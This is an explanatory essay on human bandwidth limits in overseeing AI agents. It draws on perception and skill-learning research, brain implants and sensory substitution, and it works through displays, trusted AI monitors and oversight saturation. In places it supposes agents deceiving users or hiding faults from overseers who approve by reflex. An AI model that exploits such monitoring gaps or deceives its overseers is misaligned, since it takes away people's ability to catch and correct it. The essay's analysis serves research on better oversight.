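# Can People Learn to Take In High-Bandwidth Signals from AI Systems?

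## Why would an overseer need to take in more, and what would that mean?

An overseer is a person who watches what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does and can question, correct or stop it. The job has grown harder with the spread of AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks by themselves. They search databases, write and run code, and start other agents to help. Agents write and act much faster than a person can read, so engineers, lawyers and safety researchers often say that human "bandwidth" limits oversight. Most of the evidence on whether practice can raise that limit comes from research on perception, skill and attention that had nothing to do with AI.

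A recent case gives a sense of the quantities. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that agents running its Claude models had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' part in the discovery as "only high-level direction". Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, gives the details of the run. The scientists handed over one brief: find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, and went through 215.6 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. One agent planned and ran each task, a second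 agent reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They filed 19 reports for people to review. (A scientist in Copenhagen disputes that Claude made the finding independently, as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) relates. That quarrel is about credit and leaves the volume of work as it was.)

Someone who tried to follow along, reading 240 words a minute without stopping to eat or sleep, would cover about 310,000 words in 21.5 hours. That is about 326 words per session, or roughly a page. Someone who read twice as fast would cover two pages per session.

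English prose runs to about three quarters of a word per token, so the enzyme search's 215.6 million tokens would come to about 160 million words, which would take fifteen months to read without sleep. This estimate is probably too high, because token totals often count the same text many times. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026), a case study of one investigator's agents, reports that 82.9 per cent of the tokens recorded in May were cache reads, meaning stored text that the model took in again. If the same share held for the enzyme search, about 28 million words would remain, and much of that would be DNA sequence and database output that nobody would read word for word. Reading all 28 million words would still take eighty days, while the run took less than one. To keep up, a person would have to read about ninety times faster, so doubling their reading speed would fall far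 short.

Anthropic's scientists could manage because they read almost none of what the agents produced. Spending 21.5 hours on nineteen reports would leave time to read about 16,000 words for each. But people who work this way learn little beyond what the agents chose to report. An agent found the enzyme system itself while away from the main line of the search. It was reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it noted a repeating pattern "by eye", counted the repeats and searched the literature. An overseer following the main line would have had no reason to look there, and could just as easily have missed a mistake.

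*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow, with the activity compounding as the number of agents grows. It also describes how people review less carefully under this load. They come to over-trust automated output, repeated requests for approval wear them down until they approve by reflex, and in time they may lose the knowledge they need to judge the work. All of this can happen well before any visible failure.

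### Three meanings of bandwidth

"More bandwidth" for overseers can mean different things, and a device that improves one of them may not improve the others. All are measured in bits. A *bit* is the information a person gains by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Two bits distinguish four possibilities, and ten bits distinguish 1,024. *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* gives the example of a colour picture, which needs 24 bits for each point on the display, eight each for red, green and blue.

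The *input rate* is how much data per second reaches the eyes, ears or skin, whether or not the person uses any of it. A common computer screen has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and refreshes sixty times a second, so it displays about three billion bits of raw picture data per second. A screen of random static has the same input rate as a screen of text.

The *information rate* is how many bits per second a person takes from a signal and uses correctly in a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain-computer interfaces, uses typing as an example. Which key a typist presses counts as information because it changes the text, but how hard they press it and whether they blink between keystrokes don't count. Human information rates are low, typically about 10 bits per second in the survey by Zheng and Meister that the article discusses.

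Taking in more can also mean basing one judgement on more evidence. For the same 949 sessions, a screen could show one small square per session, coloured by how far that agent has strayed from its task. An overseer glances at the screen and picks a square to open. If every session is equally likely to be the bad one, this choice conveys just under ten bits (the base-2 logarithm of 949 is 9.9), which takes about a second at the rate just given. Yet the choice draws on 949 readings. A list describing each session in ten words would support the same choice, but would take the overseer forty minutes to read.

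Rare faults pull the two quantities further apart. If one action in a hundred is faulty, a perfect verdict of "fine" or "faulty" carries on average

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits,

because someone who always guessed "fine" would already be right 99 times in 100. An overseer who judged one action every second and never erred would therefore have an information rate below a tenth of a bit per second, and any laboratory would be glad to hire that person. So a low ceiling on the information rate does not by itself rule out good fast oversight. The harder matter is whether a person can bring enough evidence to bear on each verdict in the time available.

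The coloured squares are an example of an *encoder*, the device or program that turns a signal into something a person can see, hear or feel. Encoders do much of the work of detecting faults. A program has to compute how far the agent has strayed before a square can change colour, and if the program errs, the square can look normal during a bad session. This also makes results hard to interpret. If an overseer catches more faults after a month with a new display, the improvement may come from practice or from the display itself, and distinguishing the two requires a comparison with untrained people using the same display.

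### The case for fast oversight

Some safety researchers have proposed that overseers monitor AI systems through visual displays rather than by reading plain text. They distinguish between slow and fast oversight. In slow oversight, people spend days or weeks collecting logs and transcripts, running controlled experiments on a model's internals, holding meetings, and deciding whether to halt a deployment or change the training. In fast oversight, a person must judge and act within seconds or minutes, for instance to recognise a deceptive pattern in live output and block it. The field has mostly worked on slow oversight. The researchers argue that people process text too slowly for fast oversight, whereas the visual system has higher bandwidth, handles more in parallel and is better at noticing anomalies. The proposed displays range from coloured text to video generated from a model's *activations*,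 the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input.

Reading is also visual, so the claim has to be about the form of the signal rather than the sense that receives it. The input rate is plainly higher, but it is doubtful that the information rate is, since the figures are so similar across very different human tasks. The argument is strongest as a claim about evidence per judgement, because a glance at a picture might show an overseer more of what the agents are doing than a paragraph could. Some anomalies would also take practice to spot. Anyone can see a red square among green ones, but an odd texture in a video of activations would stand out only to someone who had learned the ordinary textures by watching ordinary runs for a long time.

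An earlier suggestion, from an online discussion of ways to enhance human thinking, relies even more heavily on learning. A language model processes a passage of text, and an encoder turns the resulting activations into colours and shapes, sound, or vibrations on the skin. The learner receives the passage and the pattern together. The pattern seems like noise at first, but the proposer expects that after a great many pairs the learner would acquire a "text sense" and read the meaning from the pattern alone. As a precedent, the proposer cites a vest that translates the layout of a room into vibrations, which wearers reportedly learn to interpret over time. The proposer hopes learners would take in information faster and perhaps also gain a feel for the model's internal representations, which is what would interest an overseer.

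One immediate objection was that this amounts to diagrams of high-dimensional data, which people already have. The proposer answered that the patterns would look nothing like normal diagrams and that the learner would get their meaning from the pairing. Another immediate objection seems more serious. A network that starts from random weights may represent concepts in a way peculiar to itself, and it is unclear why a human brain would be able to learn it. If so, an overseer who had mastered one model's patterns might have to start over when the company replaced the model.

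The training would also be slow, because the learner has to read the passages. At 240 words a minute, a hundred-word passage takes 25 seconds, so an hour of practice yields at most 144 pairs, and a thousand hours at most 144,000. Nobody knows whether that would be enough. The vest may be a poor guide here, because its wearer can check the signal by walking into the room and touching the wall, while someone learning a text sense can check it only against the text.

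Neither proposal comes with an experiment. A simple, fair first test of the text sense would show the learner patterns for new passages, without the text, and ask questions about the content. It would then compare the score with what the same person achieves by reading the passages for the same number of seconds. An equivalent test of the visual displays would use recorded runs with known faults. Whether either idea works depends on how well people learn unfamiliar codes.

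### Why not leave it to a trusted AI?

One objection, most of which the advocates of fast visual oversight accept, is that a trusted AI can take a person's place in fast oversight if it can already do anything a person can do in a few minutes. A trusted AI is a model, usually a weaker one, that its operators do not expect to work against them. It reads faster than any human, and its operators can run a thousand copies.

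Some evidence supports the reply. *oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* reports on an AI assistant that writes explanations. Its developers had a language model score many candidate descriptions for how well each matched reality, then trained a small model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama, on the descriptions that scored well. The resulting specialised model outperformed the general-purpose GPT-4, which is probably about ten times its size. An assistant can thus be good at oversight work without being very capable in general, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a weak and trustworthy monitor. But one comparison on one kind of task does not establish that such models can take over an overseer's whole job. The enzyme search had a different weakness. A second agent reviewed every task, but the reviewers ran the same model as the workers, Claude Mythos 5, and may well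 have shared its blind spots.

The advocates make two exceptions. Some high-stakes decisions come up rarely enough that the cost of human labour is bearable, and in some domains the weak trusted models may not be robust enough to rely on.

The exception for high stakes is narrow, because fast human judgement is useful there only if delay is itself harmful or dangerous. If the agent can wait, its operators can pause it and let people take a day over the decision, which is slow oversight and needs no special display. Still, there are cases where waiting isn't safe. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective with agents. An irreversible action can't be rolled back at all. The exception for weak monitors covers more cases, but it shrinks whenever the trusted models improve. It would last longest where people and models make different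 mistakes, because a person would then catch some of what the monitor misses, even if the monitor is better on average.

As long as law and policy require a human overseer, it also matters how much that person can take in, even if a machine could do the job better. *Regulating AI Agents* holds that meaningful human oversight requires people who can monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. The demands on such a person are large. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists several: giving permission during operation, assessing the accuracy of the agent's selections, evaluating the safety of its steps and foreseeing their consequences, all while pursuing the goal they started the agent for. It adds that governance frameworks set out such duties but give little guidance on whether overseers can realistically meet them at each decision point.

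### What would count as success

A person's confidence that they understand a display is weak evidence that they do. Months of training on a display of shifting colours could easily produce that confidence without the understanding. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents on coding work. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their detection of defects varied substantially. They ran tests and reviewed what the agents had made, but none of these checks could have revealed a hidden fault, and they sometimes misread the results.

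A better measure is the number of real faults an overseer catches per hour, at a rate of false alarms the organisation can accept. Even a low rate of false alarms can add hours of checking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of the 949 sessions contain a serious fault and a practised overseer flags 8 of them. If the overseer also flags 5 per cent of the sound sessions, that adds 47 false alarms. At ten minutes per flag, checking all 55 takes more than nine hours. If the false alarm rate is 1 per cent, there are about 17 flags, and checking them takes under three hours for the same 8 faults.

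Researchers can measure this by planting known faults in recorded runs and scoring people before and after practice. They should compare the scores with at least two baselines: how well the same people do with plain text in the same time, and which faults a trusted AI monitor catches alone. An overseer who finds only faults the monitor has already flagged adds little, however fluently they read the display, but one who finds three that the monitor missed may be worth a long training.

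## How fast can people use information, and is the limit fixed?

Most discussion of a human bandwidth limit goes back to one estimate. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed decades of research on tasks from typing to memory contests and concluded that people use information at about 10 bits per second in nearly all of them. They were struck by how much faster the senses take in information. A single cone cell, the type of light receptor used in daylight vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has six million cones, so its input rate can reach about 1.6 billion bits per second, of which the person uses roughly one bit in every hundred million.

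If ten bits per second were a fixed human limit, practice could help an overseer use those ten bits better but not take in more each second. Whether the estimate shows a fixed limit depends on how Zheng and Meister calculated it and whose performance they used.

### The arithmetic behind ten bits

Suppose a person might take any of several actions aᵢ in the next second, each with a probability p(aᵢ). The uncertainty about what they will do, called the entropy, is

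H(A) = −Σ p(aᵢ) log₂ p(aᵢ).

Eight equally likely actions give 3 bits, and if one action is nearly certain the entropy is close to zero. But some of the variation in what people do, such as how hard a typist presses the keys, has no bearing on the task. Zheng and Meister therefore subtract whatever would remain unpredictable to someone who knew the full context C, meaning the task and everything the person had done so far:

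I = H(A) − H(A|C).

When a typist copies a manuscript without errors, H(A|C) is zero, because the manuscript determines each keystroke. All the entropy in the keystrokes is then information the typist transferred from the page to the keyboard.

An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second, at about five characters per word. The number of keys on the keyboard would suggest four or five bits per character. But English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, an estimate that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1951. So the typist's rate is

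2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

To test whether slow fingers explain this, Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks in which people take in information without having to move quickly. In the memory sport Speed Cards, contestants look through a shuffled deck for as long as they like and must recall the order of all 52 cards, starting five minutes after first seeing them. A deck has 52! possible orders, about 2²²⁶, so a contestant who recalls it perfectly has taken in about 226 bits. The record holder in 2018 looked at the deck for 12.74 seconds, which gives a rate of 17.7 bits per second.

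Blindfolded speedcubing separates looking from moving even more clearly. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements. Tommy Cherry inspected his for 5.5 seconds (11.8 bits per second), then solved it blindfolded in only slightly more time. If hands were the bottleneck, solving the cube should have taken much longer than inspecting it. Meister concludes in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that neither the fingers nor the voice limits people much.

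The survey by Zheng and Meister gives these rates:

| Activity | Whose performance | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | world record holder | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | laboratory participants | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris | top-ranked players | about 7 |
| Typing English | advanced typists | 10 |
| Playing the strategy game StarCraft | professionals | 10 (about 17 at the busiest moments) |
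| Moving the arm quickly between targets | well-practised participants | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | world record holder | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | audiences at a comfortable pace | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | world record holder | 17.7 |
| Reading English | ordinary readers | 28–45 |
| Speaking | speakers of 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 50 viewers | 30–50 |

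Zheng and Meister consider many of these numbers rough, probably accurate to within a factor of two. The figure for speech is too high because it counts much of the redundancy in language as information.

### Reading and glancing

Overseers mostly look and read, and only occasionally respond. The entries for reading and object recognition are therefore the most relevant to them, but are also among the least certain.

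The reading figure comes from eye movements. The eye rests on a spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters, which makes 28 to 45 letters per second, or 28 to 45 bits per second at one bit per letter. That would be 340 to 540 words a minute, which is faster than most people read. At 240 words a minute, the pace assumed earlier for the enzyme search, the rate is 20 bits per second. Speed readers reach 700 words a minute, or about 60 letters per second, but they understand less, so their information rate stays well below 60 bits per second. We also can't tell from eye movements whether a reader used every letter, as we can from a typist's copy.

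The evidence for object recognition is a 1956 experiment in which George Sziklai showed 50 people sixteen line drawings at once for half a second. Everyone could name at least one object, most named two, and one person named three. Given about a thousand common nouns for things one can draw, each name carries about ten bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. But people may have kept working out what they had seen after the drawings vanished. If two names took a full second, the rate would be 20 bits per second.

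Most of these viewers failed to name fourteen of the sixteen drawings. An overseer who glanced at a board of sixteen unfamiliar pictures would probably do about as badly, and might not notice. The detail people see falls off steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze, but they feel that they see the whole scene sharply and in full colour, an illusion psychologists call subjective inflation. A display meant to be read at a glance would work better with signals that stand out without detailed inspection, as the coloured squares do.

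So perception may well be two to four times faster than typing. That would be a useful gain, but the enzyme search would have required reading about ninety times faster than usual. The fastest rate in the table is only about ten times the slowest.

### How much practice these figures already contain

Nearly everyone in the upper half of the table is a champion, a professional or a well-practised participant. Zheng and Meister say that people reach their capacity only in special conditions, such as skilled work or the pressure of competition.

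Ordinary people type at a rate well below the quoted ten bits per second. A Finnish team recorded 168,000 volunteers, who averaged 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024). By the arithmetic above, that is about 4 bits per second. The ten-bit figure assumes 120 words a minute, which only a small fraction of the volunteers reached. The gap must be even wider for memorizing cards. Someone who needed five minutes to learn a deck would take in 0.75 bits per second, compared with the record holder's 17.7.

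An overseer starting on a new kind of display would therefore begin far below ten bits per second and could improve a great deal, perhaps reaching that rate with practice. But improvement may have a limit. The people in the table who devoted years to quite different pursuits ended up between 5 and 18 bits per second, which suggests that practice stops helping at some point. This evidence is indirect, because nobody followed the same people from their first day to their last, and none of these sports has rules designed to maximize the number of bits.

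One reported rate is far higher than the rest. In 1970, Charles Stromeyer and Joseph Psotka described a woman who could mentally combine two patterns of 10,000 random dots each that she had seen on different days. She had looked at each pattern for two minutes, so she would have had to take in nearly 100 bits per second. No supporting report has appeared since, and Zheng and Meister doubt the 1970 report.

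Practice can also make people faster without raising their rate in bits. A typist copying random letters must take in 4.7 bits per letter (log₂ 26), so at ten bits per second they should manage about two letters a second, instead of the ten they manage in English. Typists do slow down drastically on random text. Knowing English lets them copy far more letters per second at the same information rate, because they can predict most of what is coming.

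In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) argue that people handle the predictable part of a signal with very little processing, so their measure counts only the surprises as information processed in real time. Experts reduce the load in a related way when they remember familiar groups of items, called chunks, as single units. An overseer who knew how an agent's ordinary runs go could therefore get through much more log per second. But they could also miss a fault that looks like ordinary work, just as proofreaders tend to see the word they expected and miss the misprint.

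### Practice on quick choices

Psychologists have tested more directly whether practice changes the limit by having people repeat a simple choice-reaction task thousands of times. In this kind of task, a signal appears and the participant makes the matching response as fast as possible.

The data go back to 1885. As *Information Theory and Cognition*, a review of the field, recounts, the German philosopher Merkel had people rest their ten fingers on ten keys. The Arabic numerals 1 to 5 stood for the fingers of the right hand and the Roman numerals I to V for those of the left, and participants lifted the finger that matched the numeral they saw. William Hick reanalysed these results in 1952 and ran similar experiments with up to ten lamps. He found that reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of alternatives M:

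reaction time = α log₂(M + 1).

The added 1 stands for the possibility that nothing has appeared. Ray Hyman repeated the work in 1953, measuring the alternatives in bits, and found that reaction time rose in a straight line, by about a fifth of a second per bit. People therefore gained information at about 5 bits per second. By this rule, every doubling of the options on an overseer's panel would add 0.2 seconds to each choice, and going from 31 options to 1,023 would add a full second.

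The rule describes beginners. In a review of visual choice reactions, Teichner and Krebs (1972) found that reaction time follows a somewhat different function once people have done at least 3,000 trials. At one trial every three seconds, 3,000 trials take only two and a half hours. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a paper on how habits take over from deliberate choice, cites other researchers' finding that well-trained people's reaction time no longer depends on the number of choices.

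In the classic demonstration, Mowbray and Rhoades (1959) had one person practise choosing between two alternatives and among four. After about forty thousand trials, the person was as fast with four as with two. Choosing among four carries two bits and choosing between two carries one, so the information rate was twice as high with four. If both reactions took a quarter of a second, for instance, the rates would be 8 bits per second with four alternatives and 4 with two. Similarly, Mowbray (1960) found that people without any laboratory training took no longer to name a printed numeral when there were more possible numerals, presumably because they had been reading numbers aloud since childhood.

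Seibel (1963) tested participants with ten lights, one for each finger. Any combination of lights could come on, making 1,023 possible patterns, and participants had to press all the corresponding keys together. After more than 75,000 trials, they responded in roughly 0.4 seconds, about 25 milliseconds slower than with 31 patterns. Hyman's beginners would have needed an extra second for the same increase in patterns. Picking one of 1,023 patterns takes about ten bits of information, so Seibel's participants were responding at about 25 bits per second, five times the beginners' rate.

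Picking one of the enzyme search's 949 sessions also takes ten bits. A practised overseer with a ten-key pad could therefore, in principle, select any session in less than half a second if the lights showed which one to pick. In oversight, though, working out which session to pick is the hard part.

How those people became so fast also limits what one can conclude. If all the patterns came up equally often, each appeared only about 73 times in 75,000 trials, which seems too few for people to have learned a thousand separate habits. More likely, each finger learned to follow its own light, so that ten easy yes-or-no reactions ran side by side. A judgement such as "this agent is hiding something" does not divide into separate reactions like these. The 25 bits per second also leaves out the pause before the next pattern, so nobody sustained that rate for an hour. The training was also long,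 since 75,000 trials at three seconds each take more than sixty hours.

Adding more possible signals may slow people's responses partly because each signal then appears less often and was last seen longer ago. In *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, van 't Wout (2017) varied the number of signals while keeping frequency and recency constant for some of them. For those signals, the effect of number shrank by about two-thirds. Part of the slowness therefore comes from how rarely a signal is seen, which is a problem for oversight because serious faults are rare. Training could help by showing these faults much more often than they occur in real work.

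*Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes Donald Laming's deeper objection to treating Hick's slope as a capacity. He pointed out that sending one signal at a time "affords no opportunity for the sophisticated coding on which Shannon's theorem depends". If Laming is right, 5 bits per second was never the capacity of a channel, and the people who exceeded it had used practice to remove a delay that slows beginners. Even so, the best result after that enormous amount of practice was about 25 bits per second, which is close to the rate for reading.

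### Telling one level from another

Many displays for overseers would show a quantity, such as how far an agent has strayed from its task, as a shade, an angle or a pitch. The overseer would have to recognise a level without another to compare it with. Psychologists call this absolute identification.

Practice can help people tell apart more levels of a single quality than researchers long thought possible. In 1956 George Miller reported that people can reliably distinguish only about seven levels, or 2.8 bits, and for decades most researchers believed that practice hardly helped. In a study by Rouder, Morey, Cowan and Pfaltz (2004), participants practised naming the lengths of lines and kept improving well past that limit. Because the study had only three participants and a somewhat unusual procedure, Dodds, Donkin, Brown and Heathcote (2011) tested more people, with more usual procedures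 and other qualities. Practice helped with the length and slope of a line and the pitch of a tone, but not with loudness. The gains depended largely on how well people did at the start and on the number and spacing of the levels.

A designer who expects overseers to train for months would thus do better to encode a warning's strength as pitch than as loudness. Going from seven levels to fourteen adds only one bit, but the finer distinction may still matter when an overseer would open the session at level six but not at level five.

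Practice can greatly reduce how long a signal needs to last. Nickerson and Freeman (1974) played people sequences of four tones. Untrained listeners identified them fairly accurately at five tones per second, and one highly practised listener did about as well at 500 per second. At that speed the whole sequence lasts eight milliseconds, so the listener can hardly have followed the tones one by one and probably recognised the overall sound of each burst. But if the sequences differed only in the order of four tones, there were 24 of them, and naming one conveyed 4.6 bits at either speed. A listener who needed a second to decide was still working at under 5 bits per second. Claims that a person has learned to "read" a very fast signal are therefore worth checking to see whether the person takes in more information per second or only recognises shorter signals.

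### Does the estimate leave too much out?

The best-known objection is that Zheng and Meister ignore most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that they had left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk and recover from tripping. Including those, he said, would make the bit rate "vastly higher", though he thought the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) later published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

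Deciding whether an agent is deceiving its users looks like a conscious task, so the concession applies to most of an overseer's work. But a driver keeps a car in its lane with constant small corrections and hardly thinks about them. The objection hints that an overseer might learn to respond to an agent's drift in the same way, if an encoder could turn it into something like the drift of a car. No experiment has shown this for any signal from an AI system.

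Steering at least seems to follow different rules from pressing keys. Lam and Zénon had people track a target continuously, and separated what people could predict from the errors they had to correct. The information in the corrections rose as the task became harder. So in tasks like this, the measured rate depends partly on how hard the task is, and an easy task will give a lower rate than people can reach.

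The figure also depends on which differences in behaviour count. For a typist, only the choice of key matters, but a pianist's timing and force are also part of the performance. If a pianist playing ten notes a second deliberately chooses among eight distinguishable combinations of timing and force, each note carries three more bits, which adds 30 bits per second. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, raises a similar objection. It argues that the sensory input to a decision is most likely part of conscious experience, and that complex action depends on continuous feedback between sensing and moving, so counting only the final choices misses much of what happens.

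This is a fair criticism of ten bits per second as a measure of mental life. It matters less for oversight, where an organisation can say which differences count, such as whether someone notices a fault.

The estimate is lower under a stricter definition. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated the capacity of cognitive control, the processes by which people select and prioritize what to attend to, at 3 to 4 bits per second. They varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long each stayed visible, then measured how accuracy changed as more bits arrived per second. Overseers depend heavily on this kind of selection. Meister told The Transmitter that it is like driving, where the eyes move between mirror and speedometer and each glance requires a different ten bits. An overseer watching 949 sessions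 has to choose among many more places to look.

### What an overseer has to send back

All these rates describe people responding as fast as they can. An overseer usually only has to decide whether to let an agent continue or stop it. If one action in a hundred calls for a stop, a perfect decision carries about 0.08 bits, as worked out earlier. A typist's ten bits per second would be enough for more than a hundred such decisions a second.

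Mistakes lower the figure further. Suppose an overseer stops 80 per cent of the faulty actions and 1 per cent of the sound ones. Their decisions have an entropy H(A) of about 0.13 bits each, more than a perfect overseer's, because they press the button more often. But about 0.09 bits of that is H(A|C), the variation that remains once we know whether the action was faulty, leaving only 0.04 bits of information about faults. Better evidence, or more skill in reading it, would increase that amount, but a faster button would not.

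The overseer's typing speed can become a bottleneck when they want to correct the agent instead of stopping it. An average typist takes about 24 seconds to type a twenty-word instruction, which is a long time if the agent is still running. Speaking the instruction at 160 words a minute takes under eight seconds.

### Would a brain implant lift the limit?

Elon Musk's company Neuralink develops implants that connect the brain to a computer. In 2018, he said its long-term purpose was to make that link fast enough for people to live in symbiosis with AI. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said. "It's just too slow."

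Zheng and Meister call the belief behind this the Musk illusion. People do and think things one after another, but because they could choose any one of about a thousand things in the next second, they feel as if they could do them all at once if only their bodies were faster. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second, and that he might as well use a telephone.

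Devices that let paralysed patients communicate have not come near the limit. One turned imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. Another decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, about half the speed of an advanced typist. That speed is very valuable to someone who can't speak, but a healthy overseer could say the twenty-word instruction aloud faster than they could send it through the speech decoder.

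An overseer would gain more from an implant that sent information into the brain. Surgeons have placed electrode arrays in the eyes of blind patients to feed camera images to the surviving cells of the retina, but after decades of work all of these patients remained legally blind. Zheng and Meister would rather have a computer recognise the objects and people in view and describe them aloud, since a person uses very little of the information in a scene. The failure of these implants is weak evidence about human limits. Healthy eyes deliver far more data to the brain and people see well with them, so the electrodes may be too crude. Receiving conclusions instead of raw signals may suit a blind person, but part of an overseer's job is to check the programs that draw those conclusions.

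*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (July 2026) explains why adding electrodes might help less and less. It distinguishes between the signals an implant can record, the brain states a computer can tell apart in those signals, and what the person confirms as their own message. A decoder might pick up a word that the user considered and rejected, or was only reading silently. The more such states it finds, the more the user has to confirm, which takes time.

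*World's fastest brain-computer interface* reports figures for such a gap. A computer extracted 701 bits of information per minute from electrodes on the scalp, but only 183 bits per minute were useful when people used the system to select targets. The computer extracted 898 more bits per minute from the best participant than from the worst, but the best participant's advantage in actual control was only 47 bits per minute. Part of this ceiling came from the system's design. It offered 32 targets and took a second and a half per selection, so even a perfect user could not have exceeded 200 bits per minute. The gap illustrates the article's distinction, but it does not show that the users had no more information to convey.

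*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* acknowledges that the question is open. All existing estimates come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the head. The article considers such a stream unlikely, because brains evolved to control bodies and keep similar rhythms across mammals whose brain volumes differ by a factor of thousands. It also mentions that implants could detect attention, fatigue or the brain's error signals before the person reports anything, which might suit overseers better than fast messaging. For example, a system might pause an agent when the overseer's brain registers something odd that the overseer has not yet put into words. Like any other display, such a system would have to be tested to see whether it caught more faults or only produced more false alarms.

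A 2026 proposal in an online discussion of ways to amplify human intelligence takes the opposite view. Its author argues that, once the hardware exists, passing thoughts between brains needs few new scientific discoveries. A virtual-reality headset and a suit that touches the skin would first give the wearer thousands of known sensations, and a model would learn from these how that brain responds and how to evoke the same responses. The model would then learn to predict what the person will say or write some seconds later. Finally, it would link two people, who would keep talking aloud so that their conversation exposed its mistakes. The author expects the pair to communicate better through the link than by speech after about four months. With a mathematician's help, the author would bet on understanding most of modern algebraic topology in a week instead of a year. The author puts the chance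 that the whole project fails at around 45 per cent.

A limit of ten bits per second does not rule out the topology example. A 500-page textbook has perhaps 1.25 million characters, which at one bit per character would take 35 hours to send at that rate. People need a year because they have to understand the material, and a faster link would help only if understanding could be sent, which nobody has shown. The author relies mainly on the speech decoder mentioned above, which got about one word in four wrong with a large vocabulary, and on a smaller study that predicted speech before it happened. A critic in the discussion pointed out that one of that study's accuracy figures, 68 per cent, came from choosing among ten short phrases. If its errors were spread evenly, that amounts to 1.4 bits per phrase. Both studies read signals out of the brain, but an overseer would need a device that writes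 meaning into it. Even if everything went as the author hopes, users would still have to spend those four months learning to understand the signals.

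## Can people learn a new sense through the skin or the ears?

A device that writes meaning into the brain remains a proposal, but people have been learning to use unfamiliar signals through the skin or the ears for more than fifty years. Most of their devices perform *sensory substitution*, which delivers through one sense what another normally receives, such as a camera image presented as vibrations on the back. Others perform *sensory augmentation*, which delivers information that no human sense normally receives, such as compass direction.

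They all work in much the same way. A sensor such as a camera or microphone picks up a signal, and an encoder turns it into vibrations, weak electric pulses or sound. At first the user notices only buzzing or noise. Then they do something, such as turning the camera or reaching for a cup, and feel or hear how the signal changes. They also find out whether they guessed right about what was there. After enough rounds, they know what the changes mean. The "text sense" and the activation displays described earlier have a sensor and an encoder, but so far they give the learner very little to do.

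### Pictures on the back

Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues introduced the best-known device of this kind in *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969). They built 400 small vibrators into the back of a dental chair in a 20-by-20 grid. A television camera stood on a tripod beside the chair. The vibrators that matched bright areas of the camera's picture buzzed against the sitter's back sixty times a second, and the rest stayed still. The sitter aimed the camera by turning two wheels and could zoom in and out.

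*Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) reports tests with thirty blind people and more than fifty blindfolded sighted people. Nearly everyone could follow a moving stripe or centre a white disc almost at once. Learning to identify objects took longer. Seven people who had been blind from birth spent over 40 hours each in the chair and practised on about 25 objects, including a coffee cup, a telephone and a stuffed animal. They could take 15 minutes to identify a new object, but often needed less than 10 seconds by its fifth appearance. Each new object also took less time to learn than the one before.

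Looking down at a table through the camera, they could also describe how the objects on it were arranged, even when one partly hid another, because objects further back appeared higher on their skin. Some ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the image. Bach-y-Rita, Tyler and Kaczmarek (2003) report in *Seeing with the Brain* that users of such systems, which had between 100 and 1,032 points, learned to recognise faces and to bat a ball as it rolled off a table, with over 95 per cent accuracy.

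One of the chair experiments compared skin and eye on the same data. Six blind people with 15 to 40 hours of practice judged pictures through their backs, while six sighted people judged the same pictures from a small screen that showed the state of all 400 vibrators as dots. The two groups were almost equal at telling whether stripes ran up or across. They made one mistake between them in 480 answers, and took 1.2 seconds through the skin and 1.1 seconds by eye. The skin group did worse at telling which way a checkerboard tilted, getting 83 per cent right in 8.4 seconds, compared with 97 per cent in 2.8 seconds for the eye group. White and colleagues attribute much of the delay to the tripod's clumsy wheels.

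An overseer with healthy eyes would therefore gain little from moving an easy signal from the screen to the skin, and could lose a good deal by moving a hard one. Using the skin makes more sense when the eyes are already busy.

### Who moves the camera

The chair's users learned much faster when they controlled the camera. White and colleagues asked people to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart. With the camera fixed and nobody correcting their mistakes, people still scored close to chance after 60 trials. When the experimenters corrected them, they reached 60 per cent correct after 54 trials and took about 6 seconds per answer. When they could also sweep the camera across the shapes, they were right every time by the third block of 18 trials and answered within a second.

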